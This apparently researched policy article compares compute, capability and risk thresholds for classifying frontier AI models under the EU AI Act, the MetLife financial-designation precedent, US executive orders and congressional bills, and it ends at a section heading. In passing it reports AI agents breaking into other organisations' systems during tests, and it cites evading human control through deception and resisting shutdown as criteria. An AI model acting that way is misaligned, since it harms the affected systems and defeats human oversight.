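# Systemic risk as a legal category for general-purpose AI models

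## What it means to classify a model by its risk before any harm occurs

Systemic risk is a legal category for AI models that could do large-scale harm to public health, security or society. The developer of a model in the category takes on extra duties, such as testing the model for dangerous abilities, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model from theft, whether or not it has ever hurt anyone. The European Union wrote the category into its AI Act of 2024. US lawmakers have written similar categories under other names, and financial regulators applied the same idea to banks and insurers earlier. A regulator who classifies a model in advance has to rely on a forecast of harm, whereas a court that awards damages works out who caused an injury that has already happened.

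General-purpose AI models are the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. *Article 3* of the Act, in the European Commission's edition, defines them as models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other firms can build into many different products. The same model may draft contracts, write software and answer questions about virology.

A model with such a broad range of uses cannot be judged the way products usually are, by what it is for. For ordinary AI systems, the Act relies on an "intended purpose", which the provider (the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name) states in its instructions and sales material. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) gives an example in which the purpose determines whether a system is legal. The Act bans software that infers workers' emotions,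 unless it is used for medical or safety reasons.

A general-purpose model has no purpose specific enough to classify it by. The Act has a concept of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but misuse of such a model is hard to foresee. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the methods for foreseeing it as immature, because what a model can do depends on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it. The paper adds that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. The Act's drafters therefore attached the category to the model itself. According to the European Commission's *Recital 110* (recitals are the explanatory paragraphs that precede an EU law's binding articles), the risk grows with a model's capabilities and reach, and depends on factors such as its autonomy and the conditions of misuse.

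### Likelihood, severity and expected harm

The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Putting a number on either one requires making a choice first.

A provider could truthfully report very different probabilities of harm for the same model, depending on which event it chooses to measure. Gasiola and colleagues contrast the chance that a single interaction with an AI system causes harm, which is usually low, with the chance that at least one interaction does so during a year, which may be high. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-billion chance of contributing to a disaster in any single conversation, and people hold a billion conversations with it in a year. If the conversations are independent, the chance of at least one such disaster that year is about 63%.

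Measuring severity requires a unit. Deaths and financial losses are easy to add up, but there is no agreed unit for damage to free expression or democracy. According to Gasiola and colleagues, the Commission's assessment of the AI Act's likely effects concluded that it could not put a monetary value on the Act's effects on fundamental rights.

The standard way to combine probability and severity is to multiply them for each possible event and add up the results. The sum, called the expected harm, is an average over everything that might happen. An event with a 1 in 20,000 chance each year of killing 1,000 people has an expected harm of 0.05 deaths a year, the same as a level crossing where one person dies every twenty years. Few people would want a regulator to treat the two alike. An extreme harm can score as minimal because it is improbable, which Gasiola and colleagues call the blind spot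 of expected risk.

Gasiola and colleagues describe an approach they call severity-first, in which the regulator sets a threshold for severity and estimates probability only for the systems that meet it. A regulator who screened for probability first would discard rare catastrophes before considering how severe they were. They think the AI Act's rules on prohibited and high-risk systems already follow the severity-first order.

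### Risk, capability and compute thresholds

Legal duties need a threshold at which they begin. This threshold can be based on the model's risk, its capabilities, or the amount of computation used to train it.

A **risk threshold** limits the likelihood of a harm of a given severity. Older industries have used such limits for decades. Ziosi and colleagues cite the US aviation rule that a failure preventing safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. They also cite British nuclear regulation, which treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) sketches an AI equivalent in which a system may raise the chance of cybercriminals doing X amount of damage by at most Y percentage points.

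A **capability threshold** is a limit defined by what a model can do, such as giving a novice substantial help in making a known biological weapon. Testers can check for this before release. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports in its *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that developers' own safety policies all set some kind of predefined threshold. Ziosi and colleagues find that these thresholds most often concern capabilities.

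A **compute threshold** is a limit expressed as the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives two examples, 10^26 FLOP in a US executive order and 10^25 in the AI Act. A developer can know how much compute a model will use before training starts. *Recital 112*, in the edition of the law firm Mishcon de Reya, notes that training takes considerable planning and that companies allocate the computing power up front.

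Training compute is the first measure available, but it is also the furthest from the harm, with two inferences in between. The first, from compute to capability, assumes that more computation produces more ability. This holds roughly, as the Act's drafters knew. *Recital 111* treats compute as one approximation of capability among others and calls for adjusting the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. Capability also depends on training data. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that some systems, such as those trained on certain kinds of data, might be dangerous in one area while scoring poorly on general tests.

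Inferring risk from capability takes more steps. Ziosi and colleagues give the example of a moderately resourced criminal group that uses AI to harvest email addresses, generate malware and write convincing phishing messages, then extorts small firms. A test can show that a model writes working malware. To assess the risk, an analyst also needs to know how many such groups exist, which step was holding them back, whether they could have got the same help elsewhere, how well the model's safeguards and the victims' defences hold, and what a successful attack costs. Most of these facts concern the world outside the model and can change while the model stays the same. This is why Ziosi and colleagues say that capability thresholds mainly capture the possibility of harm and often leave out the threat landscape that determines its likelihood.

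Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies decide what to do with a particular model mainly by using a capability threshold, because estimates of AI risk are currently too unreliable to compare directly with a risk threshold. A company would first define a risk threshold, as a principled statement of how much harm is too much. It would then use the risk threshold to help set the capability threshold, at the level of ability that would plausibly push the risk over the limit. If risk estimates become more reliable, Koessler and colleagues would give risk thresholds a more direct role. They also consider regulators, not companies, the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds.

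Classifying models by capability still depends on an unreliable estimate of risk, because someone needs that estimate to decide where the capability line goes. Experts from the AI, nuclear and aviation industries raised this problem at the AI Action Summit, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI: Insights from the AI Action Summit*. But making the estimate once, ahead of time and with a margin for error, has an advantage over making it again for each model while a product launch waits. Some participants were less pessimistic about risk thresholds in general, and pointed out that nuclear power was also a new industry when people began to discuss limits for it.

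### A model on both sides of the limit

Suppose the limit is a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an event that kills more than 1,000 people. Koessler and colleagues cite a similar British criterion for transporting dangerous substances, under which 1,000 deaths at a frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable. Suppose also that analysts estimate a model's yearly chance of causing an event this deadly at 1 in 20,000, but say they could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. That margin is probably modest for something that has never happened.

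| Figure used | Yearly chance | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Low end | 1 in 200,000 | one-twentieth of it |
| Estimate | 1 in 20,000 | half of it |
| High end | 1 in 2,000 | five times it |

The model passes on two of the figures and fails on the third, although the evidence is the same. Statistics cannot determine which figure a regulator should use. According to Gasiola and colleagues, a cautious regulator takes the upper bound and knowingly overstates the risk, while one who wants to avoid needless regulation takes the lower bound and knowingly understates it.

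Using the central estimate does not avoid the choice. Suppose the analysts' median is 1 in 20,000, they are 90% sure that the true figure is within a factor of ten of it, and their uncertainty forms a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. There is then about a 31% chance that the true figure exceeds the limit. The mean of their distribution is roughly 1 in 7,500, so the model fails if judged by the mean, even though it passes if judged by the median, because the high values pull the average up far more than the low values pull it down.

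Waiting to see how often a rare harm occurs would take too long to establish its probability. Even if the true chance were 1 in 2,000 a year, there would be a 99.5% chance of seeing no event in ten years. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 a year with 95% confidence would require about 30,000 years without an event. Gasiola and colleagues note that an analyst who estimates probability only by counting past events will report zero for anything that has not happened yet, which gives a provider assessing its own product a perverse incentive to collect little data. They call this kind of manoeuvre "risk hacking".

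It also matters whether the limit applies to each model or to all models combined. Twenty models at 1 in 20,000 each would all pass individually, but together they would bring the yearly chance to about 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit. Ziosi and colleagues worry that total risk can also keep rising while each model's addition looks small. Many developers measure only the risk their model adds to a baseline, which may be a competitor's latest model.

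### Presumption, rebuttal and designation

When the evidence does not show whether a model meets the threshold, its classification depends on who has to prove what, which legislators can decide in advance.

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model presents systemic risk once its training compute reaches a set threshold, so no official has to demonstrate any danger. The provider must notify the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that the model will meet it. The provider can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model, because of its particular characteristics, exceptionally does not present such risks.

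Designation requires the Commission to assess whether a model belongs in the category. Under Recital 111, it can designate an individual model if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those captured by the threshold. The criteria include the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can access. The provider can later ask for a reassessment, giving reasons.

The AI Act contains no numerical risk limit, but the example above shows how a presumption and a designation can lead to opposite results for the same model. Under a presumption, the provider would have to prove that its model's yearly chance is below 1 in 10,000. The model would stay in the category because the provider could not rule out a chance as high as 1 in 2,000. If the authority could act only by designation, it would have to prove that the chance is above 1 in 10,000. It could not do so if the chance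 might be as low as 1 in 200,000, so the model would stay out.

### Catching a harmless model and missing a dangerous one

Someone who classifies models can make two errors, and different people pay for them.

If the law classifies a harmless model as a systemic risk, the provider faces unnecessary testing, paperwork and delay. These burdens are heavier for a small developer than a large one, and the public loses any benefits the model would have provided during the delay. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends burdens in proportion to the risk for this reason. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which supports compute thresholds, likewise favors oversight that does not needlessly cover and slow low-risk training runs.

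If the law fails to classify a dangerous model as a systemic risk, most of the harm falls on strangers, such as people infected in an outbreak or patients of a hospital whose computers have stopped working. Many of them will never have used the model. The provider shares the loss only if a court later makes it pay, and no provider could pay in full for a large enough disaster. The European Commission accepts, in its published answers on general-purpose models, that a compute threshold will miss some models that pose systemic risks. A model below the threshold may still pose such risks because of its reach or because of scaffolding, the surrounding software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks.

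Lowering the threshold misses fewer dangerous models but catches more harmless ones. A regulator who accepts this trade-off can add a margin of safety, which Koessler and colleagues discuss, by setting a capability threshold somewhat below the point at which the risk is thought to become unacceptable. Only a measure that tracks the risk more closely can reduce both errors at once. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 experts for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* and describe the choice of thresholds as still unclear.

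Regulators will also hear more about models wrongly included in the category than about models wrongly left out. A firm that believes its model was wrongly included knows what compliance costs and can complain. Nobody complains about a dangerous model that was left out, because it looks the same as a harmless one until the disaster happens. In the example, even at the high end of the range, that would take 2,000 years on average.

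## The financial precedent: designating MetLife as systemically important

MetLife, one of the largest life insurers in the United States, sued regulators for classifying it as a systemic risk, and a federal court cancelled the classification in 2016. The dispute was partly about whether regulators must consider how likely a firm is to fail as well as how much damage its failure would do.

In finance, systemic risk is the danger that one firm's failure will spread to others until households and businesses can no longer borrow or make payments. Suppose an insurer owes a bank $10 billion, and the bank has $8 billion in capital to absorb losses. If the insurer pays nothing back, the bank fails too, and its own lenders lose money. An insurer that needs cash quickly can also hurt firms it never dealt with, because it has to sell bonds, which pushes down their price and causes losses for everyone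 else who holds them.

### How the Council designates a firm

Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, after a crisis in which trouble at non-bank firms helped freeze financial markets. The Act created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of financial regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary. Under section 113, the Council can place a non-bank financial firm under the supervision of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Two-thirds of the voting members must agree, including the chair.

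The Council can designate a firm if "material financial distress" at the firm could threaten US financial stability, or if the firm's size, connections or mix of activities could do so whether or not it is in distress. Congress also listed ten factors for the Council to consider, which Judge Collyer's 2016 opinion in *MetLife, Inc. v. Fin. Stability Oversight Council* sets out in full. They include the firm's leverage (how heavily it relies on borrowed money), its dealings with other large financial firms, its dependence on short-term funding and how closely other regulators already watch it.

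None of the ten factors is the probability that the firm will fail. Several affect that probability, but they also affect how severe a failure would be. A heavily indebted insurer, for example, is more likely to fail than one with little debt, and it leaves more unpaid debts when it does.

A designated firm must meet requirements on capital, liquidity (enough cash or easily sold assets to pay what falls due) and risk management. It must also write a plan for its own orderly closure. According to Collyer, the Federal Reserve had not yet set these standards in detail when she ruled, so nobody could say precisely what designation would cost MetLife.

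### How MetLife's distress was supposed to spread

The Financial Stability Oversight Council (2014) published the basis for its designation of MetLife on 18 December 2014. The Council relied only on the first ground, distress at the firm, and described the channels through which that distress could reach the rest of the economy.

One channel was exposure, since large financial institutions had bought investment products, insurance and annuities from MetLife and would lose money if it could not pay. Another was the forced sale of assets, because MetLife might have to sell investments quickly to meet its customers' demands for cash. The Council gave less weight to the possibility that MetLife would stop providing a service that customers could not easily get elsewhere.

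All of this reasoning assumes that MetLife is already in distress. Macey (2015), a law professor, told a U.S. House committee that the Council had refused to consider whether its scenarios were even remotely likely. He called this refusal inconsistent with a basic principle of risk regulation. By his account, the Council answered that the statute contains no standard of likelihood.

The wording of the Act gives the Financial Stability Oversight Council some support. Congress wrote that distress "could" pose a threat, and the Council argued in court that MetLife's claims contradicted this standard. There is also a practical argument for the Council's position, since an authority that waits until a firm looks likely to fail may act too late. By then, the firm's customers and lenders will have noticed the same signs and started to withdraw their money.

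But the Council went further than the severity-first method of Gasiola and colleagues, because it never considered probability. By its reasoning, a very safe insurer and a fragile one would be equally suitable for designation if their failures would do the same damage.

### What the court held

Collyer rescinded the designation on 30 March 2016 because she objected to how the Council had reached its decision. She did not find that MetLife was safe or too small to matter. Simpson Thacher's *MetLife Wins Court Ruling Removing FSOC’s “Too-Big-to-Fail” Designation* (2016) notes that she accepted that the Council could legally consider the company for designation.

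On vulnerability, the court held the Council to its own 2012 guidance, which named six categories of evidence. Three of them (size, interconnectedness and the lack of substitutes for a firm's services) were meant to show how the firm's distress would affect others, and the other three (leverage, liquidity risk and existing regulatory scrutiny) how vulnerable it was to distress. According to Hughes Hubbard's *Risk Is in the Eye of the Beholder*, the court found that the Council had ignored this grouping and used all six only to assess the effects of distress.

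Collyer wrote that an agency may change its interpretation of a statute if it explains why. The Council had changed its position on vulnerability while insisting that it had not. She found a second unexplained change in how the Council interpreted a threat to financial stability. Her ruling on vulnerability therefore did not establish that Dodd-Frank always requires an estimate of how likely a firm is to fail. The Council could still drop the assessment if it acknowledged the change and explained it.

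Her ruling on cost was stricter because it did not depend on what the Council had promised. The Council had counted the presumed benefits of designation but refused to consider the costs. Collyer held that this was unreasonable in itself, relying on *Michigan v. Environmental Protection Agency*, a 2015 decision in which the Supreme Court faulted another agency for ignoring costs. According to the passage Hughes Hubbard quotes, no regulation is "appropriate" if it does significantly more harm than good. The court found it impossible to tell whether MetLife's designation did.

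In its *Brief for Appellant*, the Financial Stability Oversight Council disputed the finding on vulnerability, arguing that it had analysed all three vulnerability categories and that the judge had misread the guidance. Jacob Lew, then Treasury Secretary, objected more broadly, in remarks reported by JD Supra (2016), that the court had imposed requirements "that Congress never enacted". The appeals court dismissed the case in January 2018 at both sides' request, so no higher court settled the matter.

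### Three changes of mind about likelihood

The Council has since changed its position on likelihood twice and has proposed to change it again. It describes these changes in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal.

| Guidance | Likelihood of distress | Costs of designation |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Assess vulnerability, as the court read it | No commitment to weigh them |
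| 2019 | Assess likelihood | Designate only if benefits justify costs |
| 2023 (replaced 2019) | No assessment | No commitment to weigh them |
| 2026 proposal | Assess likelihood, but distress need not be "reasonably likely" | Designate only if benefits justify costs |

The 2019 version passed unanimously, according to regreport.info's *Guidance ‘transforms’ non-bank designation process with cost-benefit analysis, more* (2019). Under that version, the Council was to look first at risky activities across the whole market, and to single out a firm only if regulators could not deal with the risk that way. The 2023 version removed this order of priority and the two tests. After Collyer's ruling, the Council had a stronger legal case for openly removing the likelihood test than for removing the cost test, since her objection to ignoring costs would apply regardless of the guidance.

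Under the March 2026 proposal, the Council would quantify the likelihood of distress where it can. One of the tools it lists is "distance to default", which compares the gap between a firm's assets and its debts with how much the value of those assets usually moves. If a firm has assets of $100 billion and debts of $90 billion, and the value of its assets typically moves by $4 billion in a year, it is 2.5 typical moves away from insolvency. If the moves follow a bell curve, the chance of a fall that large within a year is about 0.6%.

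The Council would make its estimate assuming that the financial industry is under stress and the economy is weak. If a crisis doubled the typical move to $8 billion, the same firm would be only 1.25 such moves from insolvency, and the chance would rise to about 11%.

A cost-benefit test needs such a number because the benefit of preventing a failure depends on how likely the failure was. Suppose the firm's failure would cost the economy $500 billion, supervision would halve the chance of it, and designation would cost $5 billion a year. With the calm-year figure, the expected benefit is about $1.6 billion a year, so the Council should not designate the firm. With the crisis figure, the expected benefit is about $26 billion a year, so it should. If one year in ten is a crisis year, the average benefit is about $4 billion a year, which is slightly too low to justify designation.

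The Council seems aware that such estimates are fragile. In its Federal Register proposal, it says that the failure of financial companies is unpredictable, so it would use the analysis to examine what could cause a firm's distress and how much good designation would do, rather than try to show that distress is reasonably likely. The Council also asked the public what level of likelihood should lead it to further action, which suggests that it had not settled on one.

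The proposal would also require a more severe threat. Under the 2023 framework, a threat to financial stability means events that could "substantially impair" the financial system's ability to support economic activity. The Council would now require a disruption that could inflict "severe damage" on the broader economy. It acknowledges that its more demanding process could delay action against a firm when designation would have been the better response.

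The 2023 guidance appears to still be in force. The U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) of the Council's July meeting describes the new version as unfinished, and *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), an account of the September meeting, mentions no vote on it.

### Classifying by a score or a head count

Other regulators have avoided this argument by classifying firms with numbers that leave likelihood out.

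The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, uses a score to identify global systemically important banks. The score covers five categories: size, interconnectedness, how hard the bank's services are to replace, complexity and cross-border activity. For each category, the committee calculates the bank's share of the total for a sample of the world's largest banks. The score is roughly the average of the five shares, in hundredths of a percent. A bank with 2% of the total in every category scores 200. That is above the cut-off of 130, so the bank must hold extra capital equal to 1% of its risk-weighted assets, and banks with higher scores must hold more.

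The Committee chose to measure how much damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely the bank is to fail. Because the score is a share, no bank's score would change if every bank in the sample doubled in size. Supervisors can use their judgement to add a bank that scores below the cut-off.

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 has a simpler test. An online platform or search engine with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, counts as "very large" once the European Commission designates it. Its operator must then assess and reduce systemic risks every year, including the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, public health and children. The Commission's first list, in April 2023, included TikTok and Wikipedia. An operator can dispute the user count, but it cannot avoid designation by showing that its users come to no harm.

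These numbers differ in how directly they relate to the harm. A loan from one bank to another raises the interconnectedness part of the score, and losses would spread through that same loan. A count of users measures how many people a platform could affect, but not how badly. Training compute is the least directly related of the three, since it measures neither the links between firms nor the number of people exposed.

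### Comparing an insurer with an AI model

The financial rules are a precedent for imposing duties before harm, since MetLife did not have to be in distress for the Council to designate it. The same disagreement about likelihood can arise when an authority designates an individual AI model. If the authority publishes a method that includes likelihood and then considers only severity, the provider can make MetLife's argument, although a European court would apply different law.

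The evidence is much better in finance than in AI. Regulators have decades of data on failed banks and insurers, and share prices indicate every trading day how close a firm is to trouble. There is no comparable market signal for the chance that an AI model will help someone start an epidemic. If the Council still describes failures as unpredictable despite all this data, an AI regulator has less reason to expect to calculate a reliable probability.

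Financial regulators also know how the harm would spread. They can add up what MetLife owes each bank and estimate how far bond prices would fall if it had to sell its bonds. Harm from an AI model may instead depend on a criminal deciding to misuse it or on the model taking a damaging action that nobody asked for, and neither appears on a balance sheet beforehand.

Another difference is that MetLife becomes dangerous when it runs out of money, whereas an AI model can do harm while its provider is profitable and the product works as designed. Online platforms are a closer comparison here, since a popular platform can spread illegal content even when its business is sound. This difference limits which financial remedies AI regulators can borrow. Extra capital makes a bank less likely to fail and absorbs some of the losses if it does. An AI provider with more capital could compensate more victims,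 but its model would be just as capable of helping an attacker.

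## Executive Order 14110: models posing a serious risk to security and public health

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required developers of the most powerful AI models to report to the government because of what those models might do. An executive order is the president's instruction to federal agencies, and it can bind companies only where Congress has given the president that power. President Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, but bills before Congress still use its main compute threshold.

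### What counted as a dual-use foundation model

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines a "dual-use foundation model" as an AI model that is trained on broad data and can be used across a wide range of contexts. Such a model generally learns by self-supervision, predicting parts of its data without human labels. It has at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. It also performs very well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks that pose a "serious risk" to national security, including economic security, or to public health or safety.

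The order gave three examples of such tasks:

- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws in a wide range of targets
- evading human control through deception or concealment

A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses. This makes sense if users can get around the safeguards or someone who steals the model can remove them, but it also meant a developer could not leave the category by making its product safer.

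Although the definition uses the word "risk", it works as a capability threshold. Applying it would have required deciding what counts as "high levels of performance" or "substantially" easier, but not estimating how likely an attack was. The order attached no number to either phrase, so two careful testers could have disagreed about the same model.

### Two numbers in place of the definition

The order required the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly. Until the Secretary did so, the reporting duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences.

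Another part of the order explicitly inferred a model's capabilities from its training compute. It directed Commerce to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. Until Commerce determined which models those were, a model would "be considered" to have such capabilities, without any test of its hacking ability, if it took more than 10^26 operations to train and its developer used a large enough computing cluster.

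The compute thresholds for reporting and the definition cover different models. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter per token (a word or piece of a word, or in biology a letter of sequence). A general model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would use about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. It is large enough for the definition and might be good at finding software flaws, but it uses only a sixteenth of the compute that triggered reporting. A biological model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 2.5 trillion tokens, would use just over 10^23 operations and trigger reporting, although it is too small for the definition and its data are not broad.

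The order does not explain why it used these two thresholds. A lower threshold for biology is easy to defend in principle, because a model trained only on genetic sequences can be small and still become very good at designing them. ESM3, a protein model announced in 2024, exceeded the biological threshold but was far below the general one. This argument does not justify 10^23 in particular, however, and it is no reason to think that every large biological model is dangerous.

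Only a few very rich companies could cross the general threshold of 10^26 operations, but a start-up could cross the biological threshold of 10^23. The best AI chips of 2023 performed roughly 10^15 operations a second, so 100,000 of them would need about twelve days to reach the general threshold, and 100 would reach the biological one in the same time. Real training runs take two or three times longer because chips rarely work at full speed.

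### Reporting duties under a defence law

The order required companies to report on three matters:

| Subject | What the company had to report |
|---|---|
| Training | Current and planned work on such models, and how the company protected it from sophisticated attackers |
| Model weights (the parameters, which are enough to run a copy) | Who owned and held them, and how the company protected them from theft |
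| Red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave | The results, and what the company had done to reduce the dangers |

Companies that only intended to develop such a model had to report too. Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to disclose its location and total computing power.

The reporting provisions required companies to inform the government, but not to wait for approval or withhold a model that did badly in tests. Until a federal standards body had written guidance on red-teaming, a company had to report the results of any tests it had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication. A company that had run no such tests would have had no results to report, which gave it a reason not to test.

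The order's legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the president could direct industry towards national defence. The Act also lets the president collect information from companies, a power the Commerce Department already used to survey defence suppliers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce agency that also runs export controls, planned to extend those surveys to AI. Its proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), would have turned the order's duties into a regular programme. According to the law firm Steptoe, companies would have reported every quarter and answered the agency's follow-up questions. The bureau justified this on defence grounds, arguing that AI models need to withstand cyberattacks and have limited risk of misuse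 by foreign adversaries or others.

That justification is stronger for some parts of the category than for others. A model that helps an enemy attack power stations is plainly a matter of national defence, but it is harder to say the same of every commercial chatbot trained with more than 10^26 operations, since most users want help with emails or homework. An opponent could argue that Congress authorised surveys of what industry can produce, and that permanent reporting on the safety of a consumer product amounts to regulation. The government's best answer is that it asked only for information, which it needs to determine which commercial models matter for defence.

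According to the law firm Hinckley Allen, the agency expected the rule to affect only a small number of "well-resourced technology companies". Companies that failed to comply would have risked civil and criminal penalties. A quarterly report is a minor cost for a firm that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model, and a leak of its plans or security arrangements is probably a more serious worry.

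The Bureau of Industry and Security took comments on the rule until 11 October 2024. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the basis for the rule, about three months later.

### From revocation to a secret threshold

Three days after the revocation, Trump signed an order telling officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025). In December 2025 he signed another, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), whose stated aim is US leadership and "dominance" in AI. Neither order restored the reporting duties.

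Trump's position shifted in 2026, after Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* describes months of argument within the administration between officials worried about cyberattacks and officials opposed to regulation. Trump signed the resulting Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026.

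*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) introduces a new category, the "covered frontier model". Under the order, agencies develop a classified process for testing the cyber capabilities of AI models, and the director of the National Security Agency then determines the threshold for the category. Developers can ask whether a model in development qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days, according to Mondaq.

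This threshold measures something closer to the danger than Biden's does, because a model qualifies by how good it is at hacking, regardless of its size. But it covers only cyber capability, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen would not qualify for that reason. Participation is also voluntary, and the order expressly says it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

Outsiders cannot check where the line is. Officials finished the framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests secret, since a developer could train a model to fail them and an attacker could learn which abilities matter most. The rules for who takes part and what happens afterwards are less sensitive. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release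 of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that members of Congress need to see the framework to write their own rules.

By mid-October the public still did not know which models the framework covered. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) nonetheless calls it a "de facto" licensing system. That description fits if companies feel unable to refuse, which is plausible when the government is also a large customer and helps choose who gets early access.

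### The accord of 29 September 2026

Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Several AI companies had by then disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. As NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) sets out, each firm committed itself to four measures:

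- internal controls that monitor what its models can do, including in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemistry
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor
- an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems

The accord covers more dangers than the June order, but it has no threshold. Each company decides how much ability in biology is too much. A company that did not sign has no commitments, however dangerous its models. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but NDTV Profit reports that it sets no penalties and leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply.

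The signatories did accept that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. On the same day, Trump ordered agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Kumari's *US AI accord* reports that the order also asked for a proposed federal definition within 60 days, which put the deadline at 28 November. A definition that covers everything now called "AI" would probably be too broad to single out dangerous models.

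### Bills that would classify models again

Members of Congress have proposed several binding categories. The table compares three bills from 2026, as described in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

| Bill | What brings a system under it | Strongest power |
|---|---|---|
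| FRONTIER Act | More than 10^26 training operations | Suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Over $100 million in training compute and at least $500 million in revenue from the system in the previous year | Order a slowdown or shutdown |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Abilities such as speeding up AI research, breaking into secured systems and resisting shutdown | Ban release, and pause advanced development until a new agency exists |

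The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026 by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is the closest successor to Biden's order. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. But compute determines which models are covered, as it did under Biden's order. Heavier duties depend on the developer's revenue and AI spending. The bill sets no lower compute threshold for biological models, and its definition of a foundation model requires broad training data, so it would not cover a specialised biological model, however much compute the model used.

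Under this bill, the Commerce Department could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. If better training methods let developers reach today's abilities with a tenth of the compute, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations could do what now takes 2 × 10^26, and it would fall outside the law. The bill requires officials to consider such efficiency gains, but they could respond only by raising the threshold. Under Biden's order, the Secretary of Commerce could have raised or lowered the threshold.

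For the largest developers, the bill adds a test that uses likelihood. Licensed outside organisations would assess whether a developer has reduced a model's risks enough that its expected benefits outweigh them, considering the probability and magnitude of both. If an assessor multiplied probability by magnitude, a very useful model could pass despite an alarming chance of disaster. For example, a model that brings benefits worth $5 billion a year and has a 1 in 250 yearly chance of causing $1 trillion in damage would pass, because its expected harm is $4 billion a year. Gasiola and colleagues describe this blind spot of expected risk. A separate limit on the probability of the worst outcomes would remove it.

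The AI Kill Switch Act's scope excludes the incident that prompted the bill. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Broadband Breakfast notes that the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, while the bill covers systems offered to others and incidents outside structured testing. The bill's $500 million revenue threshold would also exclude the model, because an unreleased model earns no revenue.

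Senate negotiators have drafted a different approach. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes it as a duty of care for AI firms combined with a power to block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws.

None of these proposals was law at the start of December 2026. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January, but Trump can still veto their bills. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah who wrote a state bill with the same 10^26 threshold, told a Washington panel that states had stepped in because Congress had not acted (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption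 as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

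## California, New York and Illinois: deaths and dollars as the legal threshold

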